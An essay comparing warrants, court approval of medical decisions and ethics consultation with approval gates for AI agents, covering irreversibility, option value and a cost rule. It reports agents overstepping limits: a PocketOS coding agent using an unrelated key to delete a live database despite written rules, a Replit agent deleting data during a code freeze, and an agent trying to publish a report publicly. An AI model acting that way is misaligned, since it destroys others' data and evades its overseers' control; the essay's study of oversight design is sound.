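# Prior authorisation for irreversible, high-stakes actions by AI agents: what warrants, courts and clinical ethics consultation can teach

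## Permission before the act: courts, hospitals and AI agents

Prior authorisation requires someone other than the actor to permit an act before it is carried out. Police officers face this requirement when they want to search a house, and doctors face it before some grave decisions about patients who cannot decide for themselves. Software companies now apply similar rules to AI agents. For example, an agent tidying a company's computer systems might find a production database (the live store of data that the company's customers depend on), infer that nothing uses it any more, and request permission to delete it. Deleting it would save the company a little on storage if the agent is right, but could destroy bookings and customer records within seconds if it is wrong.

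An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by acting through software tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, notes that there is no agreed definition, but most definitions include some independent planning and action towards a goal set by a user. A tool call is a single action that the agent asks its software environment to carry out, such as running a command or sending a payment. The language model inside the agent only produces text. A surrounding program, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness, reads that text and executes the call. The harness can therefore always stop and wait between the model's proposal and the act.

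With an approval gate, the program uses that moment to hold the agent's action until a person or an automated check allows it. In the database case, an engineer would see the proposed deletion on a screen and click to allow or refuse it. In escalation, an agent passes a decision to a person or body with more authority, on its own initiative or because a rule requires it. Here the agent might stop, report that the database looks unused, and ask the head of the team what to do.

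A similar deletion happened on 24 April 2026. PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, was running a coding agent in a test environment. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent hit a problem with a login credential, found a digital key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a block of storage at Railway, the firm's cloud provider, that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system asked for no confirmation. PocketOS had written safety rules into the agent's configuration, but they were only text for the model to read and did not block the call. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that a person who deleted the same storage from the company's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind. The agent had used an older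 programming interface without that delay. Railway recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to that interface.

### How the three institutions work

A search warrant is a written order by a judge or magistrate permitting a specified search or seizure. In American federal cases, an officer first writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of what the police know and why they expect to find something in a particular place. The affidavit goes to a magistrate judge, who has no part in the investigation and usually decides without hearing from the person concerned. The federal rule, reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC Appendix Rule 41*, allows warrants for evidence of a crime, contraband and other illegally held items, property used or meant for use in a crime, or a person to be arrested or freed from unlawful restraint. If the sworn facts are strong enough, the judge signs an order that names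 the place and the things, and sets a deadline. The officers must account for the search afterwards. The standard federal form, U.S. Courts' *Search and Seizure Warrant* (2013), directs the officer to prepare an inventory and promptly return it, with the warrant, to the magistrate judge, a step lawyers call the return.

Courts also approve some medical decisions in advance. In England and Wales, the Court of Protection decides for adults who lack the capacity to decide for themselves. Suppose a patient has been unconscious for a year, and the doctors and family disagree about whether to stop clinically assisted nutrition and hydration (CANH), the food and fluid that staff give by tube to a patient who cannot swallow. The hospital applies to the court and files its medical evidence. Because the patient cannot instruct a lawyer, someone else must represent them, often the Official Solicitor,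 a public lawyer who acts for people in that position. The representative can question the hospital's evidence and ask for an independent medical opinion. The judge hears from the doctors, the relatives and the representative, decides what is in the patient's best interests, and commonly declares whether the proposed course is lawful. A declaration does not order the doctors to stop treatment, but it means they know the legal position before they act.

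A clinical ethics consultation is a hospital service that helps staff, patients and families resolve ethical questions or conflicts about care. For example, a family might want a ventilator kept on when the intensive care staff think it only prolongs dying. A nurse or a relative may request a consultation, as may the doctor in charge. A consultant or small team reads the medical notes, talks to the people involved and often brings them together. The team then writes a recommendation, normally in the patient's record. It usually has no power to decide, and the treating doctor remains responsible for the patient's care and may choose not to follow the advice.

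Each model would handle the database request differently. Under the warrant model, the agent would submit its evidence that nobody uses the database, and someone outside the project would rule on the request. The permission would cover only that database, and the agent would file a record of what it had deleted. The medical-court model would add someone to speak for the people whose records are in the database. Under the ethics consultation model, a few experienced colleagues would discuss the request with the engineer and give an opinion, but the engineer would decide.

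### Three arrangements for agents

Zhou and colleagues describe three common ways of placing people in an agent's work.

The first is approval before execution. The program pauses the agent before each potentially consequential action and asks for explicit confirmation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found some form of this in 15. Most of the prompts concern a single command or call, but some cover more. Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve its whole plan and later the finished code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where its actions can do little harm, and asks only when an action would cross the boundary. A person does not have to review every request. In the design set out in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*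 (Huang and Zhou, 2026), the program first blocks any action on a list of forbidden ones, whatever the circumstances, then allows any on a list of low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a human.

In review after execution, the agent acts and a person inspects the result before the work continues. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a version of this for important but reversible actions, in which the agent goes ahead and the user gets a notice and a chance to undo the action. Deleting data and sending money, by contrast, must wait for explicit approval. Under the lightest form of oversight in IMDA's scheme, the agent needs no approval while it works, though auditors may examine its actions later.

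Escalation on a risk signal sits between these. The agent works freely until a fixed rule or the model itself flags a risk, such as an action that touches sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then it halts for a human. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on stops initiated by the model, using half a million completed turns of work by its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. This is some evidence that models can detect when a task is too difficult for them. But the largest group of stops, 35%, offered the user a choice between approaches, and only 11% sought approval or confirmation before an action. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Code may not be stopping at the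 right moments, and the PocketOS agent did not stop when it most needed to.

A company can use all three at once, and many do. IMDA describes an intermediate setting in which the agent works alone and needs a human only at failures or critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount.

### Checking before and checking after

An engineer who reviews an agent's command before it runs must predict what will happen from the command, the agent's reason for it and perhaps a note of the expected effects. A refusal prevents all of the harm, but prior review delays every request sent for approval, including the many that would have done no damage. A reviewer who checks afterwards can see what happened and need not delay anything, but can only repair the harm, penalise it or stop it from happening again. How much is lost by waiting depends on whether the act can be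 reversed. If an agent spoils a file and the system keeps every earlier version, a check the next morning is nearly as good as a check the night before. If the agent deletes the only copy of a database, a later check can establish who was at fault but cannot restore the data.

People sometimes disagree about which actions are irreversible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* classes sending an email as a recoverable action, for which notifying the user is enough. IMDA lists sending communications as irreversible, along with permanently deleting data. IMDA seems right to me, since a sender can't take back a message once the recipient has read it, even if they apologise.

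Software can also combine the two kinds of check in a single action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, separates controls that must succeed before an action proceeds from controls that run alongside it and may trigger a rollback if they fail. A sensitive action may need every control to succeed before it proceeds. A warrant also combines the two kinds of check, because the judge rules before the search and receives the inventory after it.

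Railway's repair delays deletions by 48 hours. The agent's call still goes through without anyone's permission, but anyone who notices the mistake in that time can cancel the deletion before the data is lost. This works only where an engineer can put a delay between the command and the loss, which is easy for stored data and impossible for a message that has already arrived.

### Where the comparison is weak

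An agent differs from a police officer or a doctor in ways that affect nearly every feature of these institutions, most obviously in speed. Fatmi (2026) argues in *Faramesh* that agents propose actions at machine speed while people approve and audit them at human speed, so people cannot step in before every action. Fatmi's company makes an automated control layer for agents and so has an interest in this claim, but the numbers support it. His software took a median of 2.24 milliseconds to rule on a proposed action, far less than any human reader would need. Wang and colleagues note that one request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of approval prompts, and people become less attentive when they must answer so many.

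The speed reflects a difference in how much effort a request takes. An officer who wants a warrant has to gather facts, write them down and swear to them, which discourages some weak applications. An agent can generate a request, with a fluent justification, with almost no effort. Consequential requests are a small share of the total, but there are still many of them. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible, or about 8,000.

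Agents are easier to supervise than people in one respect, because the program can suspend an agent for a minute or a week with no loss to the agent, although the project may suffer. But companies can also run many copies of an agent, and Huang and Zhou describe a common pattern in which a coordinator splits a task among worker agents that run in parallel. An officer's misreading of the evidence usually affects one case, whereas copies of the same model, given the same misleading records, may all decide that their databases are unused.

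Abdelwahab adds that agents also differ from human operators in judgement. A human operator knows why they are running a command and that "production" means the live business. An agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift, and after a mistake it tends to carry on where a person would stop and ask for help. This is the view of a provider whose own interface lacked a safeguard in the incident, so it may not be impartial. But it fits what happened at PocketOS, where the agent treated a deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing a login problem.

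A judge can give weight to what an applicant says partly because the applicant is personally liable. An officer who lies in an affidavit risks prosecution, and a doctor who acts unlawfully can be sued or struck off. An agent has no career, money or liberty to lose. When PocketOS's founder asked the agent to explain itself, it produced a fluent confession that it had guessed instead of checking, but it faced no penalty. Responsibility stays with the people and companies around the agent, as IMDA insists, so a reviewer needs some other reason to trust an agent's account of the facts.

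The last difference is whom the procedure protects. A warrant protects the person searched, who is normally absent when the judge decides and would object if present. That protection continues after the search. Under the Idaho Supreme Court's rules, for example, the person can ask for a copy of the inventory and go to court to recover unlawfully seized property. An agent's approval prompt usually goes to the user who set the task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls that prompt the main point at which human judgment enters an agent's work, but the person judging wants the job finished. The prompt gives some protection to the user's own files and money, but it protects other people's interests only if the user happens to think of them. In April, some of the rental companies that relied on PocketOS could not find records for customers who had come to collect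 their cars. Had a prompt appeared, it would have gone to someone at PocketOS, and nobody would have been responsible for representing those customers.

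## Which acts should need permission first

Every system of prior authorisation has to pick out the few acts that need permission. A detective needs a warrant to search a house but not to knock on the neighbours' doors, and a doctor can change a dose without going to court. For AI agents, the usual advice is to require permission for acts that are irreversible or high-stakes. That advice is sound, but people use "irreversible" loosely, and a company that wants software to apply the rule needs a more exact definition.

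### What irreversible means

An act is irreversible when nobody can undo its main effects soon enough to matter with an acceptable amount of effort and money. Most acts are partly reversible, so it is more useful to estimate how much of the harm someone could repair later. The estimate depends on what they could restore, for whom, how soon, and with how much effort and money.

The answers can differ even within a single incident, as they did at PocketOS. The agent's command deleted the live database and the backups that the firm knew about, because Railway kept those backups in the same block of storage. Information Age reported that the most recent copy the firm could recover was three months old, so three months of reservations and new sign-ups appeared to be lost. While the incident was still going on, the founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data.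 It Confessed in Writing* that after more than 30 hours Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Railway's chief executive told ABC News his team restored the data 30 minutes after he and Crane got in touch. Tom's Hardware described the data as restored "apparently in full".

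Railway could therefore reverse the deletion easily, though PocketOS could not have done so alone. But Crane spent that Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, and no backup could give them back the time or spare their customers the wait. A deadline can also make a loss permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent wiped a finished season from a production server. Even if the makers still had the raw footage, they could hardly repeat months of editing in a few weeks.

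Irreversibility is separate from stakes, uncertainty and breadth. Shredding a spare lunch menu is irreversible but harmless, whereas taking a hospital's booking site offline is serious even though engineers can restore it. An agent may have excellent evidence that a database is unused and still be unable to restore it after deleting it. Changing the background on 10,000 employees' screens affects many people, but an administrator can reverse it with one setting. Deleting the only photograph of someone's grandmother affects one family permanently. A rule based on breadth alone would require permission for the background change but not for deleting the photograph.

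### Some hard cases

Deleting data that has a backup is safe only if the backup survives the deletion, is recent enough to be useful, and is somewhere the owner can find it in time. A check only for whether backups existed would have allowed the PocketOS deletion, even though the backups were inside the storage that the agent was about to delete.

Emails vary in how reversible their effects are. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can move a meeting it put on the wrong day, with one that writes to people outside the organisation. A correction repairs nearly all the harm from an email that gives the wrong opening hours, but almost none from one that tells a customer that another customer is going bankrupt. An email that accepts an offer may create a contract, and IMDA notes that changes are harder to reverse once they trigger such obligations. A rule that counts every outside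 email as irreversible will therefore hold up many harmless messages.

Nobody can make a secret private again once strangers have copied it. An engineer can make copies of a leaked password worthless by cancelling it within minutes, but a leaked medical record can hurt the patient for life. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss inside the company, in which Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. An automated check blocked the attempt. If it had succeeded, someone could have taken the page down later, but they couldn't have deleted the copies readers had already made.

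A payment that the bank will recall for only one day becomes irreversible after that, so a later check protects the money only if it happens within the day. A company that reviews its agent's payments every Friday would discover a mistaken Monday payment too late to recall it.

The hardest case is a series of small steps. An agent short of disk space might switch off the nightly backups on Monday, delete the old backup copies on Tuesday and rewrite the customer table on Wednesday. No single request looks alarming, because an engineer can switch backups on again, the old copies are redundant while the live table is intact, and rewriting a table is routine when a copy exists. But by Wednesday evening nobody can recover the old table. Huang and Zhou warn of actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". They recommend checking each action and also limiting the total damage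 an agent can do, for example with spending caps and restricted network access.

The check has to consider the current state of the system, because a reviewer who sees only the request can get the decision wrong. Anthropic's automated check now does this for one kind of command. Before it rules on a command that could discard a programmer's unsaved changes, it looks up whether there are any.

### Why it can pay to wait

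In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of waiting before an irreversible act. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that someone could develop now or preserve, when nobody knew how much preservation would be worth. If people will learn more later and development is permanent, preserving the land for now has extra value because it leaves them free to use what they learn. This extra value is usually called option value, or more strictly quasi-option value, since it does not depend on anyone disliking risk. Claude Henry published a closely related result, also in 1974.

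An example with invented numbers shows where the value comes from. A company pays $100 a month to store an old archive. There is a one in ten chance that an auditor will demand the archive next month, and not having it then would cost $1,500. Deleting it now saves $200 over two months but carries an expected loss of $150, for a net gain of $50. Keeping it for both months gains nothing, so a manager who compares only these two plans will delete it.

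But the company could keep the archive for one month and decide once it hears from the auditor. Nine times in ten it then deletes the archive and saves $100, and one time in ten it keeps the archive and avoids the loss. The expected gain is $90, which is more than $50, even though the company will probably have paid for a month of storage it did not need.

The case for waiting depends on deletion being permanent and on the company hearing from the auditor before it decides. If the company could restore the archive free of charge, it should delete at once, for an expected gain of $190. It should also take its $50 now if the auditor were going to stay silent until after the decision, because waiting would gain nothing.

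The argument does not always favour delay, because waiting can itself be irreversible, as when a patient gets worse while a court deliberates. An approval gate is therefore worth the delay only if the reviewer knows, or can find out, something the agent did not know.

### Paying afterwards or checking beforehand

Option value is a reason to pause, but it does not show that anyone other than the actor should decide. A company that would bear the whole loss from a bad deletion already has good reason to check its own work, so an outside check needs a different justification. In the classic treatment of this question, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) compared making people pay for harm after they cause it with setting safety requirements in advance.

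He identified four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation. If the people running a risky activity understand it better than the authorities do, liability works well because it lets them choose their own precautions. If they could not pay for all the harm they might do, the threat of damages is too weak and regulation looks better. Regulation also looks better if they would probably escape a lawsuit, perhaps because the harm is hard to trace. Administrative costs often favour liability, since courts are needed only when something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to supervise everyone, including those who are already careful.

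An earlier version of Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) places activities with significant hazards to health or the environment among those that authorities should constrain directly. But his companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), argues that using both liability and regulation is generally best, because regulators lack perfect information and the chance of escaping suit or payment weakens liability.

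For AI agents, these considerations conflict. The user who set the task usually knows far more about it than any outside authority could, which favours leaving the decision with the user and holding them responsible. The case for checking first is stronger on ability to pay, because a small firm's agent can do more damage with one command than the firm could pay for. Lawsuits may also be harder to bring than they appear. PocketOS discovered its loss quickly, but Crane blamed Railway and Cursor, the maker of the coding agent, while Railway's chief executive described to ABC News a "rogue customer AI" that held a key with full permissions. In other cases, someone whose address leaks from a company's files may never find out which agent leaked it.

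Regulation in Shavell's sense includes general standards, such as a requirement that buildings have fire exits. Requiring permission for each act costs much more to administer, because someone has to examine every request, so a company needs some way to decide when the expense is worthwhile.

### A rule for deciding

Let p be the chance that an act is wrong, H the harm if it is wrong, and r the share of that harm that someone could make good later, after subtracting the cost of doing so. Without review, the expected loss is p × H × (1 − r). A reviewer who catches a share c of the wrong acts removes that share of the loss. But every request, right or wrong, now costs something in delay (D) and in the reviewer's time (R). It is better to review first when

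p × c × H × (1 − r) > D + R.

The table applies the rule to three acts, again with invented numbers.

| | Deleting a database, no undo | Same deletion, 48-hour undo | Routine file edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance the act is wrong | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| c, chance review catches it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H, harm if wrong | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100 |
| r, share recoverable later | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
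| Expected loss that review prevents | $4,000 | $250 | $0.05 |
| D + R, cost of delay and review | $40 | $40 | $1 |
| Review first? | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent is equally likely to be wrong, and the reviewer equally good, in every column. The file edit doesn't need review because little is at stake and the system keeps earlier versions of the file. Even if half of all edits were wrong, review would prevent only 50 cents of expected loss for each dollar it cost. A 48-hour undo greatly weakens the case for reviewing the deletion, but review is still justified. With these numbers, the company should skip it only if the recoverable share exceeds 99.2%.

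Under this rule, even a poor reviewer is worth having when the expected loss is large enough. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, people caught only about 14% of dangerous commands. At that rate, reviewing the deletion with no undo would cost $40 and still prevent about $1,100 of expected loss. Reviewing an act with a tenth of the harm and the 48-hour undo would prevent about $7, which is less than the review costs.

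Cheaper review makes it worth checking more actions. If an automated check costs a tenth of a cent and causes no noticeable delay, it is worth running even on the file edit. That is a good reason to have software check every action and have people review only the few where a mistake would do serious harm.

Reviewers sometimes refuse sensible acts, and a company using the formula should add the resulting losses to D. It should also include other people's losses in H. If PocketOS had counted only its own, it would have left out what the rental companies lost that Saturday. For a series of steps like the disk-space example, the company should make an estimate for the whole series, because each step looks recoverable on its own.

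The least reliable number is p, because nobody knows it before the act and an agent that has misunderstood its task may be confident that it is right. The harm and the recoverable share are easier to estimate because they depend mostly on the type of act and the system it touches. This is a practical reason to base the rule on what an act could do and treat the agent's confidence as a secondary signal.

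### Where current systems draw the line

Singapore's framework comes close to this approach, although it has no formula. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the first version at Davos on 22 January 2026, as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The revised version of May 2026 draws on comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA treats the severity of a failure separately from its likelihood. Severity depends partly on whether the agent's actions can be reversed and whether it has access to sensitive data, while likelihood depends partly on the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task.

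IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible acts and for high-stakes ones, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision. It also recommends approval for behaviour that is unusual for the agent, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Including unusual behaviour is sensible because such behaviour gives the reviewer some evidence about p that does not come from the agent's assessment of itself. Users may add their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain amount. IMDA suggests refusing new actions by default if no approval policy covers them.

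The framework also matches rules that companies use. Dayos, a business automation company, scored each type of IT support request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer audits a sample later. For another 30%, such as correcting links between business systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and software releases to the live system.

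This scheme is clear, and it covers acts that an agent should not perform even with permission. But Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible, which is doubtful. If the agent grants access to the wrong person, an administrator can withdraw it, but cannot undo the disclosure of whatever that person read before the next audit.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, needs permission for some types of operation and not others. By default it reads files freely but asks before it edits a file, runs a command or contacts a website. Software can apply this rule without judging consequences, so the rule is hard to get around by argument or deception. But it treats a harmless edit the same as a ruinous one. Tencent partly addresses this by letting users relax the settings for low-risk projects, such as a prototype that has no keys to the live system.

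In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's Claude Code, a separate AI model called an action classifier judges the consequences of each proposed action directly, then allows or blocks it. The classifier checks for tool calls that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It is designed never to approve some acts, such as sending secrets to an outside address, and a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

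To compare auto mode with human approval, the company graded harm on a scale from 0 to 10. A 0 means a fully reversible act confined to the user's workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 means damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 means irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. The graders used a second scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the act, to separate an agent's mistakes from harm the user had ordered.

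The sample came from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an act at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is useful but not decisive, because a model did the grading and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Rates in ordinary use could also be very different from those in flagged sessions.

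The scale is a convenient measure of damage, but it would make a poor rule for approvals because it combines breadth, seriousness and reversibility in a single number. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7 whether or not a good backup exists, even though the need for prior review might depend on having one.

### Why a written instruction is not a gate

PocketOS already had a written rule about permission, which the agent quoted when Crane asked it to explain the deletion. The rule prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is the tool programmers use to keep a project's history. The agent had deleted the storage by sending a request to Railway over the internet, so the rule, read literally, did not cover the deletion. A sensible person would have seen that the rule applied even more strongly to a live database, and the agent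 wrote as much afterwards.

Better wording of the rule might have helped, but no wording could have held the call until someone else allowed it. Railway's system checked only that the digital key was valid. Crane had created that key to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete storage. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower keys, but admits that its set-up process made the broadest one the easiest to get.

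Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported a similar earlier case in which an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The freeze, too, was an instruction the agent could break. IMDA advises companies to enforce human approval through system controls wherever they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

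Crane reached the same view, and wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests making the user type the name of the storage before deleting it. That would slow down a careless person, but an agent can type a name as easily as it can send a command. His other suggestion, a message to the owner's phone, is better, as long as the agent cannot read the owner's messages.

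## What happens while permission is awaited

An owner asked whether an agent may delete some storage might answer within a minute or be away for a fortnight. Until the owner answers, the agent normally leaves everything as it is. That is fine for an unused database, but sometimes leaving things alone also does harm. Courts and hospitals in England and Wales have faced this problem for over thirty years. For much of that time, judges expected doctors to come to court before they stopped feeding a patient in a vegetative state, but not if they continued.

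### A temporary rule

A patient in a vegetative state sleeps and wakes, and may grimace or grasp by reflex, but has no awareness of their surroundings. Anthony Bland, a young football fan, was left in this state by a brain injury from the Hillsborough stadium disaster of 1989. More than three years later, his family and doctors agreed to stop clinically assisted nutrition and hydration (CANH) and let him die. *An Assessment of the Court's Role* (Halliday, Formby and Cookson, 2015) recounts that a coroner had warned his doctor of possible criminal charges. A detective then told the doctor that he would face a murder charge if he withdrew treatment and Bland died.

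In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), the hospital asked for a declaration that stopping treatment would be lawful, and the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, granted it. The judges added that, for the time being, doctors should ask the court in every similar case. The purposes, which they adopted from a judge in the court below, were to protect patients and doctors and to reassure families and the public. The UK Supreme Court's *An NHS Trust and others v Y* (2018), which reviews this history, quotes Lord Lowry's concern that a doctor who stopped treatment without asking would be "judge in his own cause".

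The judges meant the rule to last only until doctors had built up experience. Lord Goff was struck by the number of patients and the cost of each application. He hoped doctors would soon need to apply only in special cases, such as when they disagreed about the diagnosis or the relatives objected.

The rule fitted awkwardly with the law on treatment. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient only if the treatment is in the patient's best interests, and has to stop once it no longer is, so the law requires a justification for continuing. But under the *Bland* practice a doctor could continue for years without asking anyone, and needed a judge's opinion only before stopping.

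Over time the rule became firmer and broader. In 2007 a practice direction for the Court of Protection (a set of procedural instructions) stated that decisions to withhold or withdraw CANH "should be brought to the court", and it also covered patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight and intermittent awareness. An official code of practice from the same year used "must" in one chapter and "should" in another. Halliday and colleagues read these documents as creating a legal obligation, and a judge had taken a similar view in 2011. The UK Supreme Court later held that no such obligation had ever existed, because a practice direction cannot create a duty that does not already exist in law.

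### What the rule cost

Halliday and colleagues examined whether the rule still served its four purposes when doctors and family agreed. *Bland* had settled that continued feeding was not in the best interests of a patient whose vegetative state was permanent, so in such cases the judge only checked that the diagnosis was right. *Bland* had also settled that doctors who stopped feeding would not be liable for the death, so they no longer needed a declaration for protection. Nobody knew whether the procedure reassured the public.

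The rule was also hard to reconcile with the rest of medical practice. Doctors could withhold antibiotics from the same patient and let them die of an infection without going to court. The researchers compared England and Wales with other countries, using published work and answers from legal experts abroad. Northern Ireland, the Republic of Ireland and India had a similar requirement, but 14 countries, including France, Germany, Japan and the United States, did not require a court decision when everyone agreed. Israel did not permit withdrawal, Italy permitted it only if the patient had refused treatment in advance, and the position in Scotland was unclear. The comparison suggests that a health system can manage without routine court approval, but it does not show how many wrong diagnoses those countries missed.

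*Cost analysis of the legal declaratory relief requirement* (Formby, Cookson and Halliday, 2015) estimated that an uncontested application took about nine months and cost the National Health Service (NHS) about £122,000. More than half of that, £69,000, paid for care during the wait, and the other £53,000 went on lawyers, medical witnesses and court fees.

Few published judgments gave full dates, so the nine-month figure came largely from conversations with lawyers and doctors who had worked on such cases. Formby and colleagues assumed two hearings and an application paid for by the NHS, and left out the cost of judges and courtrooms. They thought a case without avoidable delays could finish in three months and cost £76,000. Delays came mainly from scheduling hearings and from a national shortage of doctors able to give the independent opinion.

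Formby and colleagues also used an earlier estimate that patients lose one year of healthy life for every £13,000 cut from NHS spending. At that rate, other patients lost more than nine such years for each application. The national total was small, since only just over 100 cases had reached court in the two decades after *Bland*.

Some of the harm was to patients whose cases reached court late. In a 2017 case that the UK Supreme Court discusses, a woman with Huntington's disease received CANH for almost a year although neither her doctors nor her family thought it was in her best interests. The judge, Peter Jackson, warned that compulsory litigation could lead to inappropriate treatment "continuing by default". The Official Solicitor replied that other factors had caused most of the delay in that case. Kitzinger (2016) describes another patient, Miss S, who received life-extending treatment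 for nearly four years before a court, with her family's support, approved its withdrawal.

### What the court added

The court procedure provided a check that hospitals might not have made themselves. The Official Solicitor always commissioned an expert to review the diagnosis, usually as a third opinion. This expert read the records, spoke to staff and relatives, and visited the patient.

There was reason to check the diagnosis, because in a 1996 British study, 17 of 40 patients whom doctors had referred to a rehabilitation unit as vegetative turned out not to be. Halliday and colleagues caution that some of these patients may have regained awareness after the referral, before any doctor would have called their condition permanent. Doctors may also take more care over a diagnosis when a life depends on it. The court procedure changed the diagnosis in very few cases. The researchers wanted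 to reform the rule, but they accepted that the procedure gave more confidence in the diagnosis than doctors could yet provide alone, because few doctors had the expertise.

Families disagreed about the procedure, and some relatives had mixed feelings. Some resented a court's involvement in a family matter or found the delay painful. Others were relieved that someone else had decided. One told interviewers that without the court "I would always feel that it was me who'd actually chosen". Halliday and colleagues suggest that a well-planned meeting between doctors and relatives could offer the same comfort. That seems doubtful for this relative, because a meeting that ends with the family's agreement might leave them feeling more responsible for the decision.

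### Agreement instead of a judge

Mr Y, an active man in his fifties, had a cardiac arrest in June 2017 and never regained consciousness. By October two specialists had assessed him and saw little hope of recovery, and his wife and children believed that he would not want doctors to keep him alive. The NHS trust asked the High Court to declare that it did not need court approval to withdraw clinically assisted nutrition and hydration (CANH) when the doctors and family agreed, and the judge made the declaration in November. The Official Solicitor appealed. The hospital continued CANH during the appeal, and Mr Y died of an infection on 22 December.

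The UK Supreme Court heard the appeal anyway and dismissed it unanimously in July 2018. It held that doctors may act without applying to court if they follow the Mental Capacity Act and the professional guidance, and they and the family agree on the patient's best interests. An application "can and should be made" if the decision is finely balanced, the doctors disagree among themselves, or someone with an interest in the patient's welfare objects. Lord Goff had hoped for a similar arrangement 25 years earlier.

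The court gave several practical reasons. Delay was almost inevitable because the courts were so busy, and proceedings put more strain on families already in distress. The British Medical Association had also warned that doctors might hesitate to start CANH if stopping it was so difficult. In place of a judge's approval, the court relied heavily on a second opinion from a senior specialist who had no part in the patient's care, worked for another organisation where practicable, and examined the patient in person.

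Mr Y's case contains some evidence for the other side. The Official Solicitor had obtained a report from another expert, who thought Mr Y would have needed more assessments, over a longer period, before anyone could reliably call his condition permanent. This expert worked only from the records. But doctors usually wait at least six months before calling a vegetative state permanent if a physical blow did not cause it, and the trust had gone to court after about five. Although everyone close to Mr Y agreed, they may have been moving too fast.

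### Twelve years before anyone asked a court

The 2018 ruling set out when doctors should apply to court, but did not ensure that anyone asked whether treatment should continue. The consequences emerged in five cases from the Royal Hospital for Neuro-disability, a London charity that cares for people with severe brain injuries.

The Court of Protection case *North West London Clinical Commissioning Group v GU* (2021) concerned a man who had suffered an electric shock. He arrived at the hospital in September 2014 and never showed any awareness. In August 2018 his brother, who had found the new Supreme Court judgment, asked for a decision about clinically assisted nutrition and hydration (CANH). A note in GU's records stated that the rest of the family disagreed, although only one son did, and that "therefore" nursing care would continue. Mr Justice Hayden called this reasoning "a troubling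 non sequitur", because a dispute was a reason to seek a decision. He added that no relative should have to press for a brother's treatment to end. The hospital's chief executive told the court that withdrawals upset staff and other patients, but Hayden held that this had no bearing on GU's best interests.

The hospital rewrote its procedures, but similar cases followed. The Court of Protection's *AB (Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment)* (2024) concerned a woman in a minimally conscious state. The hospital did not begin a formal review of her treatment until seven and a half years after she arrived, and the judge found that it had previously had no system for making such decisions. A third patient, XR, had been at the hospital since May 2018, according to Mondaq's *Some treatments may cease to enhance quality of life*, but his case did not reach court until April 2024.

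| Patient | Admitted | Application to court | Time before application |
|---|---|---|---|
| GU | September 2014 | By June 2021 | Under 7 years |
| AB | July 2015 | May 2024 | 8 years 10 months |
| XR | May 2018 | April 2024 | 5 years 11 months |
| JP | April 2016 | February 2024 | 7 years 10 months |
| OQD | April 2014 | January 2026 | 11 years 9 months |

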